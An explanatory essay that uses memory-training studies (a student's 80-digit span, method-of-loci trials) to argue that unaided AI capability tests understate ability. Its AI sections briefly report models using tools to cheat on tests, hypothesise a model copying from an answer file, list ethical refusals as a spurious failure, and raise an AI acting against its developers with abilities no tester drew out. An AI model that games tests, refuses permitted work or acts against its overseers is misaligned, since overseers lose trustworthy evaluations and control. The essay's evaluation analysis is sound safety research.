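# Memory training and AI capability tests: how far tests without aids understate ability

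## What a test without aids can and cannot show

Digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat in order after one presentation, is about seven for an untrained adult. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory* describes a college student who began in that range and could recall more than 80 digits after several hundred hours of practice. People who learn the method of loci, which involves picturing the items along a familiar route, also recall far more than their untrained scores would suggest. The early scores were accurate, but they did not predict well what the same people could do after training.

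People who test artificial intelligence face a similar problem. Evaluators give a model tasks and grade the results, and governments and companies use the scores to judge what the model could do in the world, including what harm it could cause. But the score also depends on the test conditions. An evaluator may let the model run programs, keep notes and work for hours, or may ask it a question and grade the first reply. An unaided score is the result of a test without special training, tools, stored notes or supporting software. How far does such a score fall below what the same model can do with help, and does this happen regularly enough that a reader should expect it?

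### Performance and ability

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished what a person does on one occasion from what the person is able to do. Noam Chomsky called these performance and competence in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be better or worse than competence would suggest. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or panic and fail despite knowing the material. A student can also get a sum wrong in their head but right with pen and paper.

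Developmental psychologists design tests around obstacles that can hide an ability. Babies drop their toys with no sign of expecting them to fall. Yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall and that the dropping probably reflects poor motor control. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, contrasts this with attempts to teach chimpanzees language. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even after the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, his failure was much better evidence of a real lack of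 ability than a failure to speak.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can fail for equally incidental reasons. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. Another researcher, Lampinen, repeated the test with an aid for the models, a few examples in their instructions. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

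Philosophers distinguish general from specific abilities, which helps when considering larger aids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet or ball. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve now. A model without a command line is often in the same situation. The article also separates narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide abilities, which also depend on its surroundings. An unaided score comes closer to measuring narrow ability, while a score with tools measures wide ability. A scientist who studies how the model works inside may care more about narrow ability, but anyone worried about what a criminal could do with the model needs to know about its wide ability, because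 the criminal will have tools.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which an evaluator can bring out of an existing model by prompting it or steering its internal activity, from absent ones, which the model gains only through explicit training. By that standard, the student lacked the ability to recall 80 digits when first tested and gained it through training. Giving a model a command line, by contrast, can raise its score the same day without changing the model.

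### What follows from a success and from a failure

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has at least the ability the task requires. A model that fails might still succeed with more training, better supporting software or an unfamiliar way of using it, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

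Barnett and Thiergart call a success conclusive, which goes a little too far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, just as failing one does not disprove it. A single pass may be luck, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has found that models with tools sometimes use them to cheat. The asymmetry between success and failure therefore holds provided that the model did the task itself, by a route that would also work outside the test, and did it more often than luck would explain.

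How often a model must succeed depends on its use. An airline that books flights with it needs a long run of successes, while a hacker who can retry unnoticed needs only one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the chance of at least one success in a number of attempts from the chance that every attempt succeeds. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but there is almost no chance of 20 successes in a row.

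Failures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the graders had allowed for. The company also warns that when a leading model scores zero across many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. Spurious failures disappear with a small fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples include software cutting off the instructions, a model refusing on ethical grounds, and a model submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR uses the word "tradeoffs" for failures where a fix that helps on one task would hurt performance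 on others. A model that checks every step carefully, for example, may run out of budget before it finishes. METR offered these categories as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures cluster this way. Even so, the examples show that evaluators can't classify a failure from the score alone. A truncated instruction and a bad inference both score zero, so evaluators need the record of the attempt to distinguish them.

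### The parts of an AI system under test

Many current tests examine an agent, which is a model that works on a task over many steps. Software called a scaffold (Anthropic also calls it a harness) gives the model its instructions and manages its context. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to run a command or open a web page. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the text and returns the text to the model. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the scaffold stops it.

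The model itself is a fixed set of numbers, called parameters, learned in training. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. It can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit called its context window. On a long task, early findings may no longer fit. One remedy is a memory store, a record outside the context window that the agent can write to and later read.

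Tools let the model do by other means what it does badly in text. Millière and Rathkopf cite a dispute over letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. Critics took the models' poor results as a sign that they could not reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the puzzles required counting, which the models did unreliably unless they could run a short program. The token budget, the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, also affects results. Some models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and such a model can go from failing a problem to solving it only because the evaluator allows it more tokens.

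Anthropic concludes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that leaves out the set-up is a claim about one test configuration. Their audit of academic papers suggests that readers seldom learn what that configuration was. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether that mode was on.

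### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance from a model. The techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), include prompting the model to break a task into steps, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further so that its parameters change. According to UK AISI, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power.

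The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test reports and the best score the same model reaches with better elicitation:

elicitation gap = best score found − reported score

Both scores must come from the same tasks under the same grading, or the subtraction means little. The best score found is itself only a lower bound on what is possible. Leaving chance variation aside, and counting only genuine successes, the scores stand in this order:

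reported score ≤ best score found ≤ best score possible

Nobody observes the last term. A gap of zero may mean that the original evaluators had already elicited everything the model could do, or that later evaluators did not try very hard. Even if the model stays the same, the gap grows when someone writes a better scaffold and shrinks when the original test improves.

Suppose a developer has decided to hold back any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A model solves 20% without tools, so the developer releases it. Another team then gives the same model a command line, and it solves 55%, which is 35 percentage points more. The model is already on sale, and any user could get it over the threshold in the same way. If the model had found the answer file and copied from it on 8 of every 100 tasks, its genuine score with tools would be 47%, which is below the threshold but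 still more than twice its score without tools.

### "Can" and "systematically"

One clean case is enough to prove that unaided tests can understate ability. The claim that they do so systematically is much stronger and needs a different kind of evidence.

A long list of positive gaps between the best score found and the unaided score proves very little about whether unaided tests systematically understate ability. The best score is the maximum over every set-up that anyone tried, so the gap cannot be negative if the unaided set-up is among them. To count as systematic, the gap has to be large enough to matter in most cases, across models and tasks that nobody picked for their striking results. It should also be roughly predictable from things an evaluator knows beforehand, such as the kind of task or the missing tool. The effect of one aid, chosen in advance, is a fairer measure than the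 maximum because it can be negative. METR notes, for example, that a scaffold which summarises earlier steps to save space sometimes confuses the model or drops important information.

Luck inflates the gap too. A team that tries thirty prompts and reports the highest score will report some good fortune along with it. METR's answer is to have evaluators improve the set-up on one collection of tasks and take the final score from another. Publication habits may well add to the problem, since a team that finds no improvement has little to announce. (Within UK AISI, researchers report negative results as well as positive ones.)

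Whether unaided tests understate ability occasionally or systematically matters most for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or help someone do, serious harm, for example in hacking or biology. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, often rest on the premise that a model which has not shown a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. If unaided tests understate ability only occasionally, a developer can recheck the doubtful results. If they do so systematically, they will tend to make dangerous models look safe, and more tests of the same kind will only increase confidence in the wrong result. The developer would then have to test with aids routinely or leave a margin below the danger threshold, and choosing a sensible margin requires knowing how much unaided tests tend to understate ability.

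How much elicitation is enough depends on whom the evaluator is worried about. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, so the relevant score is the one that actor could reach. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares the labour and skill of evaluators with those of potential misusers. A hundred full-time contractors can probably get more out of a model than lone-wolf terrorists could, so their best score is a reasonable ceiling for that threat. It is not a ceiling for the whole community of users, who will keep finding better methods after the test ends.

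Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle but doubt that anyone meets its conditions. They think it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important routes to harm or fail to draw out what the model can do, and they doubt that evaluators can match a hostile state. They also note that comparing testers with attackers does not cover an AI system that acts on its own against its developers' intentions, since it might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. The relevant figure for that risk is the best possible score, which is the one term in the inequality that no evaluator can measure.

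## A student who learned to recall about 80 digits

The student with the 80-digit span was Steve Faloon, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University and a serious long-distance runner. Psychologists refer to him as SF. Chase and Ericsson (1980), in *Skilled Memory*, describe his memory and intelligence as average for a college student. They paid him by the hour to practise the digit-span test for about an hour a day, two to five days a week, for more than two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one per second, and SF repeated them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he was correct and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each attempt, SF described what he had been thinking.

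The student barely improved for four days. On the fourth, he said he seemed to have a limit of eight or nine digits, as Ericsson recalls in the Nautilus article *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*. The next day he correctly recalled an 11-digit string, and his average span jumped by four standard deviations. By the 60th session he could consistently recall 20 digits, and after just over 100 sessions he could recall 40.

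Faloon's digit span grew more than tenfold, though the published totals differ slightly. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), a paper in *Science* that Ericsson and Chase wrote with Faloon, gives 79 digits after more than 230 hours of practice. A few months later, Chase and Ericsson reported about 80 digits after more than 250 hours. Ericsson's article in Nautilus gives a final span of 82. The totals probably differ because the counts stopped at different dates.

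### How he did it

SF began as most people do, by silently repeating the sounds of the digits. On the fifth day he started to treat groups of three digits as running times. He later added four-digit times, and then ages and years for groups that could not be times. He coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. The group 896 can't be a time, because seconds only go up to 59, so he coded it as the age of a very old man, 89.6. After 100 sessions he was coding 95% of the groups he heard.

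These codes helped him remember each group but did not tell him what order the groups came in. For that he used what Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure, which is an organised set of cues, learned in advance, that gives each new item a place from which it can be recalled. Before a string began, SF decided how he would divide it. He then attached each running time to its place in the plan, such as first, middle or last. (The method of loci does the same job with places along a route.)

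Suppose the experimenter reads out the 16 digits 3 4 9 2 4 1 3 1 9 4 6 2 5 8 0 7. With the plan SF used in his first month or so, he would handle them roughly like this:

1. He has already decided on three groups of four digits, with the last four left over.
2. After hearing 3 and 4, he knows that the group can be a time for one of only a few distances, including the mile. The 9 makes it a near-record mile, and the 2 supplies the tenths of a second. He attaches this time to the first place.
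3. The digits 4 1 3 1 arrive while he is still working on the first group, so he briefly holds them as sounds. They become a mile in 4:13.1, which he attaches to the middle place. He may also notice that this mile was slower than the one before.
4. He codes 9 4 6 2 as two miles in 9:46.2 and attaches it to the last place.
5. He leaves 5 8 0 7 uncoded and keeps repeating it to himself.
6. To recall the string, he goes through the three places in order. Each place brings back a running time, and each running time brings back its digits. He finishes with the four digits he has been repeating.

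This plan took him to about 18 digits: three coded groups of four, plus six digits that he rehearsed. He then got stuck because he could not keep more than three or four running times in order. On day 32 he began to cluster the groups, putting two groups of four digits before two groups of three. His span rose again until he had more than four groups in each cluster, and he got stuck a second time. On day 109 he divided the clusters into smaller ones. By the time he reached 80 digits, he was using 22 groups in a hierarchy at least three levels deep.

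### The evidence for skilled memory theory

Chase and Ericsson built a general theory of skilled memory on this case. It has three principles:

- **Meaningful encoding:** experts store new material by linking it to knowledge they already have.
- **Retrieval structure:** they attach it to cues that they will be able to produce again at recall.
- **Speed-up:** with practice, they store and retrieve it much faster.

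The evidence for meaningful encoding began with SF's own reports. Chase and Ericsson turned them into a few rules for a computer program, which correctly predicted how he would code a string 85% to 95% of the time. Because people can be wrong about how they do things, the researchers also tested the rules by experiment. On day 42 they gave him strings that did not fit his running times, and his average span fell by 20%, from about 16 digits to 12.7. In the opening run of that session, where the strings grew until his first mistake, his span fell almost to its original level. A few days later they gave him strings made up entirely of running times, and his span rose by 27%, from 15.3 to 19.5.

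SF adapted during the first of these experiments, which should have hurt his recall more if running times were all he had learned. He turned 564 into a mile in 6:04 and remembered that he had converted it, and he split 13 digits in a new way so that some of the groups would be times. His codes also contained more than running times. Ericsson (1988), in *Skilled Memory and Expertise*, reports that when even expert runners code a four-digit number as a time, they can reliably retrieve only the first two digits. People with very long spans also notice other patterns and relations among the digits.

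Some of the evidence for a retrieval structure comes from SF's speech. He recalled the digits within a group at about three per second and paused for about two seconds between groups. At the end of a cluster of groups, he paused longer and his voice fell. When Chase and Ericsson showed him one group from a 30-digit string and asked for an adjacent group, he took 4.4 seconds if the two were in the same cluster and 10.1 seconds if they were not.

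Another volunteer practised for about a hundred hours and invented her own codes from dates and times of day, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965. Her progress matched SF's up to about 18 digits and then stopped. She grouped the digits by whatever patterns she noticed instead of planning the groups in advance. Chase and Ericsson conclude that nobody can reach very long spans without a retrieval structure. One person is limited evidence for such a general claim, and she eventually quit because she had lost motivation. Still, she got stuck roughly where the theory predicts, when she had to remember the order of more than about four groups.

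The argument for speed-up is that SF's codes and hierarchy don't fully explain his improvement. He had finished nearly all of both within 100 hours, yet he kept improving for another 150. When he controlled the pace by pressing a button for each digit, he paused between groups to code them, and these pauses became much shorter over the two years. Early on, when the experimenters presented three digits a second, his span fell to eight or nine. By the end he could manage about 11 at roughly five digits a second. These results concern storing digits, and although Chase and Ericsson believed that SF had also become faster at retrieving them, they had no data to confirm it.

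### Why his short-term memory probably did not grow

Short-term memory holds a few items for a few seconds. Long-term memory has no known limit, but people normally need more time to store things in it. After SF had practiced with digits for three months, Chase and Ericsson tested him on consonants, and his span was about six. If practice had enlarged his short-term memory, he should have been able to hold more of anything, including letters.

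SF also remembered the digits for far longer than short-term memory would allow. Early in training, he could recall almost nothing from an hour's session once it was over. By the end of training, he could recall more than 90% of the digits, which Ericsson puts at 200 to 300 per session. In another test, SF recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds between hearing a string and recalling it. This should erase any digits held only as sounds, but he forgot little more than the last group, which he normally rehearsed.

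Packing more digits into each item would not have been enough either, because SF was recalling 22 groups. Seven groups of four would make only 28 digits, and Chase and Ericsson think three or four groups is a more realistic limit for short-term memory, which gives at most 16 digits.

He still needed short-term memory to take in new digits while he coded the previous group. When the experimenters made him repeat a random letter after each group, his span fell by 35%.

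Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, tested ordinary practice on more people. They randomly assigned 80 adults to practise digit span, practise one of two other memory tasks, or do no training. The 20 people in the digit group completed 20 sessions on a tablet without being taught a method, and their span rose by 18%. They did not reliably outperform people who had practised remembering positions on a screen when tested on letters, or even on digits spoken aloud. The statistics were inconclusive for both tests, so a modest benefit is possible, but there was no sign of a general increase in capacity.

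### Teaching other people the method

Chase and Ericsson taught SF's system to another runner, DD. *A Theory of Skilled Memory* (Staszewski, 1993) reports that DD's span grew from 7 to 104 digits over four and a half years. *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV* (Richman, Staszewski and Simon, 1995) puts his practice at about 865 sessions. DD's skill, like SF's, was restricted to numbers. His results show that SF was not unique and that a second person could learn the system from instruction.

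Richman and colleagues also used DD's case to test the theory in more detail. They added a learned retrieval structure to EPAM, a computer model of human perception and memory, while keeping its short-term memory small. The model matched both DD's gradual improvement and the details of his recall. It also explains how anyone could put digits into long-term memory at one per second. In the model, learning to distinguish a new kind of item takes five seconds or more, but filling an empty slot in an existing structure, like the one DD had spent years building, takes a fraction of a second.

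A program that produces the right behaviour may still work differently from the person it models. Staszewski wrote a program to predict the extra links DD noticed among the digits, such as two mile times in a row. It found 82% of the 345 links DD reported, but it also produced 202 that he did not mention. One reason for the 202 may be that the program had no time limit, whereas DD had to keep up with the experimenter.

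In *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory* (1987), Kliegl, Smith and colleagues tried to use the theory to train experts. They taught two students in Berlin, SP and BB, to use landmarks in the city as their retrieval structure. SP learned the dates of 100 historical events and turned each group of three digits into a year by putting a 1 in front, so 492 became 1492, the year of Columbus's voyage. BB learned a noun for every pair of digits from 00 to 99.

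Both did very well almost at once when they could set their own pace. On his first attempt with the full method, SP recalled 72 of 75 digits. BB had earlier made 300 attempts at the ordinary digit-span test without getting past about eight digits. With the nouns and landmarks, he averaged about 74 out of 80, but he took roughly ten seconds or more per digit.

Recalling digits presented quickly was much harder. SP eventually recalled 90 digits at one per second, but only when the experimenters built the strings from 25 dates for which he had prepared simple images. Each group of three digits had 25 possible values instead of 1,000, so the string contained only as much information as about 42 random digits (30 × log₁₀ 25 ≈ 42). On the ordinary test, his span rose only from 7 to 10. BB could recall 80 fully random digits at five seconds each, but at two seconds each his method broke down and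 he averaged fewer than six pairs. Neither student therefore matched SF on SF's own test, and it would be misleading to say that training gave them "spans of 80 to 90 digits". Their results do show that people can learn the codes and the retrieval structure quickly, but need far more practice to use them at one digit per second.

The time a test allows can completely hide a trained ability. *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits* (2009) describes Chao Lu, who spent thousands of hours memorising the decimals of pi. The study found that he was exceptionally good at memorising digits at his own pace, but his digit span was normal.

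### Long-term working memory

Skilled memory theory changed how psychologists thought about long-term memory, which had seemed too slow and unreliable for this kind of work. Delaney (2018) explains that, under the new theory, long-term memory was unreliable only when people lacked a cue that would pick out the right memory. In 1995 Ericsson and the psychologist Walter Kintsch extended the idea to working memory, the information a person keeps at hand while doing a task. They proposed that experts use "long-term working memory", keeping much of this information in long-term memory and retrieving it quickly through learned cues.

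The theory describes two ways of storing information, according to a summary on the website CogSci Summaries. An abacus expert, who needs a number only briefly, can link it to a cue and later retrieve it as the most recent item linked to that cue. Someone recalling a long string of digits needs the memory to last, so they also link the items to one another in meaningful ways. Recency alone can fail when a person uses the same structure repeatedly, as when SF recalled a group from the same position in the previous string, which he sometimes did. Ericsson and Kintsch also held that people acquire long-term working memory for a particular kind of task rather than a general capacity, which fits SF's ordinary span for letters.

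The psychologist Fernand Gobet (2000), in *Long-Term Working Memory*, objects that the theory is too vague to test properly because it leaves several mechanisms and parameters unspecified. In his other critique, *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, he argues that the term "retrieval structure" covers three kinds of memory structure with quite different properties, and that the evidence from chess counts against the theory's generality. SF deliberately built a set of empty slots, whereas chess masters, according to Richman and colleagues, spend years of study and play gradually acquiring patterns that already contain much of a familiar position. Ericsson and Kintsch (2000), in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*, replied by criticising the structures in Gobet's own model. Gobet's objections are a good reason to be careful about applying the theory to chess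 or medicine, but they weaken the explanation of SF's digit span much less, because it rests on experiments with SF himself.

### What a few trained people can show

A stable score is not necessarily the highest a person can reach. SF's early scores were stable, and he believed he had reached his limit. BB's score stayed the same through 300 attempts. Both later did far better with a suitable method, although BB also needed more time per digit.

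The same cases provide very little evidence of how often such gains occur or how large they usually are. Ericsson calls the improvement "highly robust", but the people with the longest spans were willing to practise for hundreds of hours, and SF and DD already knew many running times that they could use as codes. Another of Chase and Ericsson's volunteers never found a method and quit after a couple of weeks. The two students in the 1929 experiment that gave Ericsson the idea improved from 9 digits to 13 and from 11 to 15 in four months. The 18% gain that Norris and colleagues measured is a better guide to what ordinary practice does for most people, but they did not teach a method.

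The long spans also do not justify the suggestion in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* that there is "seemingly no limit" to what practice can achieve. In *Memory skills mediating superior memory in a world-class memorist*, Ericsson, Cheng and colleagues note that longer strings take more time to encode, which seems to have limited even people with spans above 80. To measure how much a typical person gains from a memory technique, researchers have to teach it to ordinary people and compare them with similar people who did not learn it.

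## The method of loci in trials with ordinary people

Since 1968, psychologists have taught the method of loci to thousands of students and older volunteers. Unlike SF, these people did not have to invent a retrieval structure, because a familiar route, such as the way home, already provides most of one. Their improvement ranges from recalling about two more words on a list of 25 after one lesson to scoring more than double the untrained score after six weeks of practice.

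### Places and images

Greek and Roman orators used the method to memorise long speeches. Tradition credits it to the poet Simonides of Ceos in the fifth century BCE. The Latin descriptions come from Cicero, Quintilian and the unknown writer of the *Rhetorica ad Herennium*. Bass and Oswald (2014), in *Proactive control of proactive interference using the method of loci*, point out that, according to Cicero, the places keep the facts in order and the images preserve the facts themselves.

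The user first chooses a familiar route and fixes a series of distinct stops along it. For each item, the user then pictures something vivid happening at the next stop. Suppose the words are *lemon, trumpet, doctor, carpet, justice* and *snow*, and the route runs from the garden gate through a house to the back door:

1. At the gate, a lemon the size of a football is stuck on the post, dripping juice.
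2. At the front door, a trumpet pokes out of the letterbox and blares.
3. At the hall mirror, a doctor is inspecting her own tongue.
4. On the stairs, a rolled-up carpet slides down like a sledge. (A carpet lying flat on the stairs would be too ordinary to remember.)
5. At the kitchen sink, a pair of brass scales sits in the washing-up. Nobody can picture justice directly, so the scales stand in for it.
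6. At the back door, snow bursts in and buries the mat.

To recall the list, the user imagines walking the route again and names what is at each stop. They can recite the words in reverse by starting from the back door, or find the fourth word by going straight to the stairs.

Learning the method takes some instruction. For the brain-imaging experiments in *Spatial Mnemonic Encoding*, each volunteer prepared 20 stops on a route they knew well, usually the way to their university. The day before the scan, the researchers checked that the stops were suitable and asked the volunteers to describe aloud the image they had made for each word on a practice list. The volunteers then practised four times at the speed of the real test.

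A person using a "memory palace" imagines a route they already know well, so everything they use to retrieve the words is in their memory, not in a physical aid such as labels stuck around a room. Bass and Oswald had students draw their routes and then turn the drawings face down before the first word appeared. Seeing the real places may even reduce recall. In experiments by Kemp and van der Krogt, students who could see the locations while learning the words recalled fewer of them. A written list is a different kind of help, because it works only for someone who still has it.

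### Why the route helps

Recall often fails because one cue leads to too many memories. When someone who has just heard 25 names of fruit thinks "fruit", all the names compete, which psychologists call cue overload. The method of loci gives each word its own place as a cue. This advantage weakens when people put several items in one place, and the psychologist Herbert Crovitz recommended a limit of about two.

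The fixed order of the stops also lets the user continue after forgetting an item. In the simpler link method, the user connects each item to the next, so forgetting the doctor may mean losing everything after her. On a route, a user who forgets what was at the hall mirror can still go on to the stairs. Henry Roediger compared several techniques in 150 students and found the method of loci better than linking and about as good as the pegword method, which replaces the places with a memorised series of cue words.

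If the method of loci helps mainly by supplying cues, it should help less when the test provides them. *The method of loci in the context of psychological research* (Ondřej, 2025), a review of 83 experimental studies, reports some evidence of this. De Beni and Cornoldi found that the method gave a clear advantage when people recalled words, but very little when they recognised them.

Chandra, Fiete and colleagues propose a brain mechanism in *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (*Nature*, 2025). "Scaffold" here means a pattern of brain activity, not the software around an AI model. They built a computer model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in both memory and navigation, and of the grid cells that send it signals, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves. Together, these cells produce a very large set of stable states before the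 model has stored anything. The model stores a memory by linking its content to one of these states. It stores a sequence by learning the steps between states, which is much easier than learning to get directly from one detailed scene to the next.

Storing too many items in this model makes the memories lose detail gradually, whereas in many earlier models it ruins all of them at once. The model also suggests that a familiar route is so useful because its landmarks are already tied to the stable code, so new items can be attached to them.

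This is a simulation, and experiments with people have given mixed results on how much the spatial part of the method matters. Caplan and colleagues found that people did not need to imagine moving through the space, and that the method of loci worked no differently from other methods that use a fixed set of cues. But the volunteers in *Spatial Mnemonic Encoding* did better with places than with pegwords. Neither result is strong evidence against the model, because it uses its spatial code for all sequences, even those unrelated to space.

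### What a short lesson adds

Bass and Oswald tested the effect of one lesson in the method of loci in a study of 94 psychology students. About half received 25 minutes of instruction, including a five-minute video by the memory champion Andi Bell, and chose five places in each of five rooms at home. The others were told only to remember the words. All the students then saw and heard 25 names of fruit, one every ten seconds, in five lists of five. In a final test on all the words, the students who had learned the method recalled an average of 15.5 and the others 13.6.

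The lesson helped more as students learned more lists of fruits. On the first list, students taught the method recalled 95% of the words and the others recalled 88%. On the fifth, they recalled 70% and 50%. Every student in the comparison group reported using some strategy, most often repeating the words or remembering first letters, so the experiment measured the advantage of this method over whatever students do anyway.

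Researchers combine such results by expressing each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread:

d = (average score with the method − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

For Bass and Oswald's final test, the difference of 1.9 words divided by a standard deviation of about 4 gives a d of 0.48.

Twomey and Kroneisen (2021), in *The effectiveness of the loci method as a mnemonic device*, pooled 13 randomised trials, most of them at universities. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, an average person using the method would beat about 74% of the comparison group. Adjusting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often, changed the estimate little. But in most of the trials, the researchers did not report how they randomised people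 or whether they concealed the assignments beforehand, so some of the groups may have differed from the start.

Ondřej's review is larger, and its overall estimate is higher. Using data from 3,006 adults, he estimates an effect of 0.88 (interval 0.47 to 1.25) on immediate serial recall, which is repeating a list in order straight after learning it, compared with rehearsal, or simply repeating the items. This overall figure combines studies that differ in design and participants. The results for older adults compare the same people before and after training, so they include any gain from taking a test twice. For young adults in studies designed mainly to test the method, the estimate is only 0.42, and its interval extends to zero. The estimate rises to 0.75 when Ondřej adds young people who took part in research on ageing.

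Ondřej also found very strong statistical evidence of publication bias. Two standard corrections for the exaggerated results of small studies gave estimates of 0.04 and 8.24 for the full set of adults. The first would mean that the method has almost no effect, and Ondřej calls the second implausible. He judged 89% of the experiments on its effectiveness in young adults to be at high risk of bias, and rated the quality of the evidence as very low for effectiveness and low for brain imaging. The method very probably helps, since Twomey and Kroneisen's estimate held up under their checks and the better-designed studies of long training also suggest a benefit. How much a short lesson helps is still uncertain, and 0.88 is too high an estimate to rely on.

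In some conditions the method worsens recall. Moè and De Beni gave 90 high-school students passages of text to remember. Among students who heard the passages, those who used their own routes recalled far more than those who rehearsed (d = 2.06). Among students who read the passages, the same technique lowered recall by 1.23 standard deviations. Reading and picturing a route both use vision, and the researchers had designed the written condition so that the two would interfere with each other. Ondřej left the written results out of his main estimate for this reason. That is defensible for measuring the method at its best, but students do much of their learning from written text.

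### What six weeks of practice adds

In the best-known study of long training, Martin Dresler and colleagues first tested 17 memory athletes, all ranked in the world's top 50, on a list of 72 words. Goldman (2017), in *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say*, reports that the athletes recalled nearly 71 words after 20 minutes, while an untrained comparison group recalled about 40. The list was too short to show the athletes' full advantage. *Hippocampal–caudate nucleus interactions support exceptional memory performance* reports that such athletes have memorised 300 random words in 15 minutes without a mistake.

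The researchers then recruited 51 young men who had never used a memory technique and divided them into three groups. One group practised the method of loci online for half an hour a day over six weeks. Another did a different kind of memory exercise over the same period, and the third did no training. Dresler and colleagues report in *Neuron* that the loci group recalled about 26 of 72 words before training and about 62 after. The group with the other exercise improved by about 11 words and the untrained group by 7. Most of the loci group's gain therefore came from the method, but taking the test again seems to have added several words.

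Four months later, with no required practice in between, the loci group still recalled about 22 more words than at the start, which would put them at roughly 48. Goldman describes their results as similar to those straight after training, which slightly overstates how much they retained. He also describes the last list as new, but according to the paper it was the list from the first session. The other two groups took the same test and did not keep a comparable gain, so familiarity with the words cannot explain the difference.

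This result fits the claim that people can recall far more than their untrained scores suggest. The results of the short lessons fit it much less well. Bass and Oswald's 25 minutes of training raised recall by 14%, while six weeks of training more than doubled it. Even after subtracting the untrained group's improvement, the six-week gain was about as large as the original score. However, Bass and Oswald's test had less room to show a large effect. Their students already recalled more than half of the 25 words without the method, so even a perfect score would not have doubled the average.

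An experiment by Weinstein and colleagues avoids this problem because it compared several ways of teaching the method on the same list of 20 words. According to Ondřej's calculations, students who received standard instructions beat those who rehearsed by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The advantage rose to 0.86 with more elaborate instructions and 2.10 with training in the method. These figures are imprecise because the 100 students were spread over all the conditions, but students who practised the method did much better than those who were only told about it.

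Twomey and Kroneisen's estimate, by contrast, hardly changed when they allowed for the number of sessions, though their trials may have varied too little for this analysis to detect much. Six weeks of daily practice is very unusual in this literature, where most studies test students soon after teaching them. The evidence for a large gain in ordinary people therefore depends heavily on a few studies of long training, including Dresler's, which trained about 17 men with an average age of 24.

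### Little transfer to other abilities

The memory athletes do not claim to have better memories in general. "They lose their car keys as frequently as you and I do," William Shirer, one of the study's lead authors, told Goldman.

*Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the method of loci with an exercise meant to improve memory more broadly. In the dual n-back task, people see a series of positions while hearing a series of letters, and respond whenever the current position or letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. Fifty young adults practised this task for 20 days and raised their average best *n* from 2.2 to 5.7. Another 50 practised the method of loci, and 48 did no training.

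Both kinds of training are supposed to have increased digit span, but the gains were tiny:

| Group | Digit span before | Digit span after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual n-back | 9.30 | 10.14 | 0.84 |
| Method of loci | 9.62 | 9.98 | 0.36 |
| No training | 9.50 | 9.67 | 0.17 |

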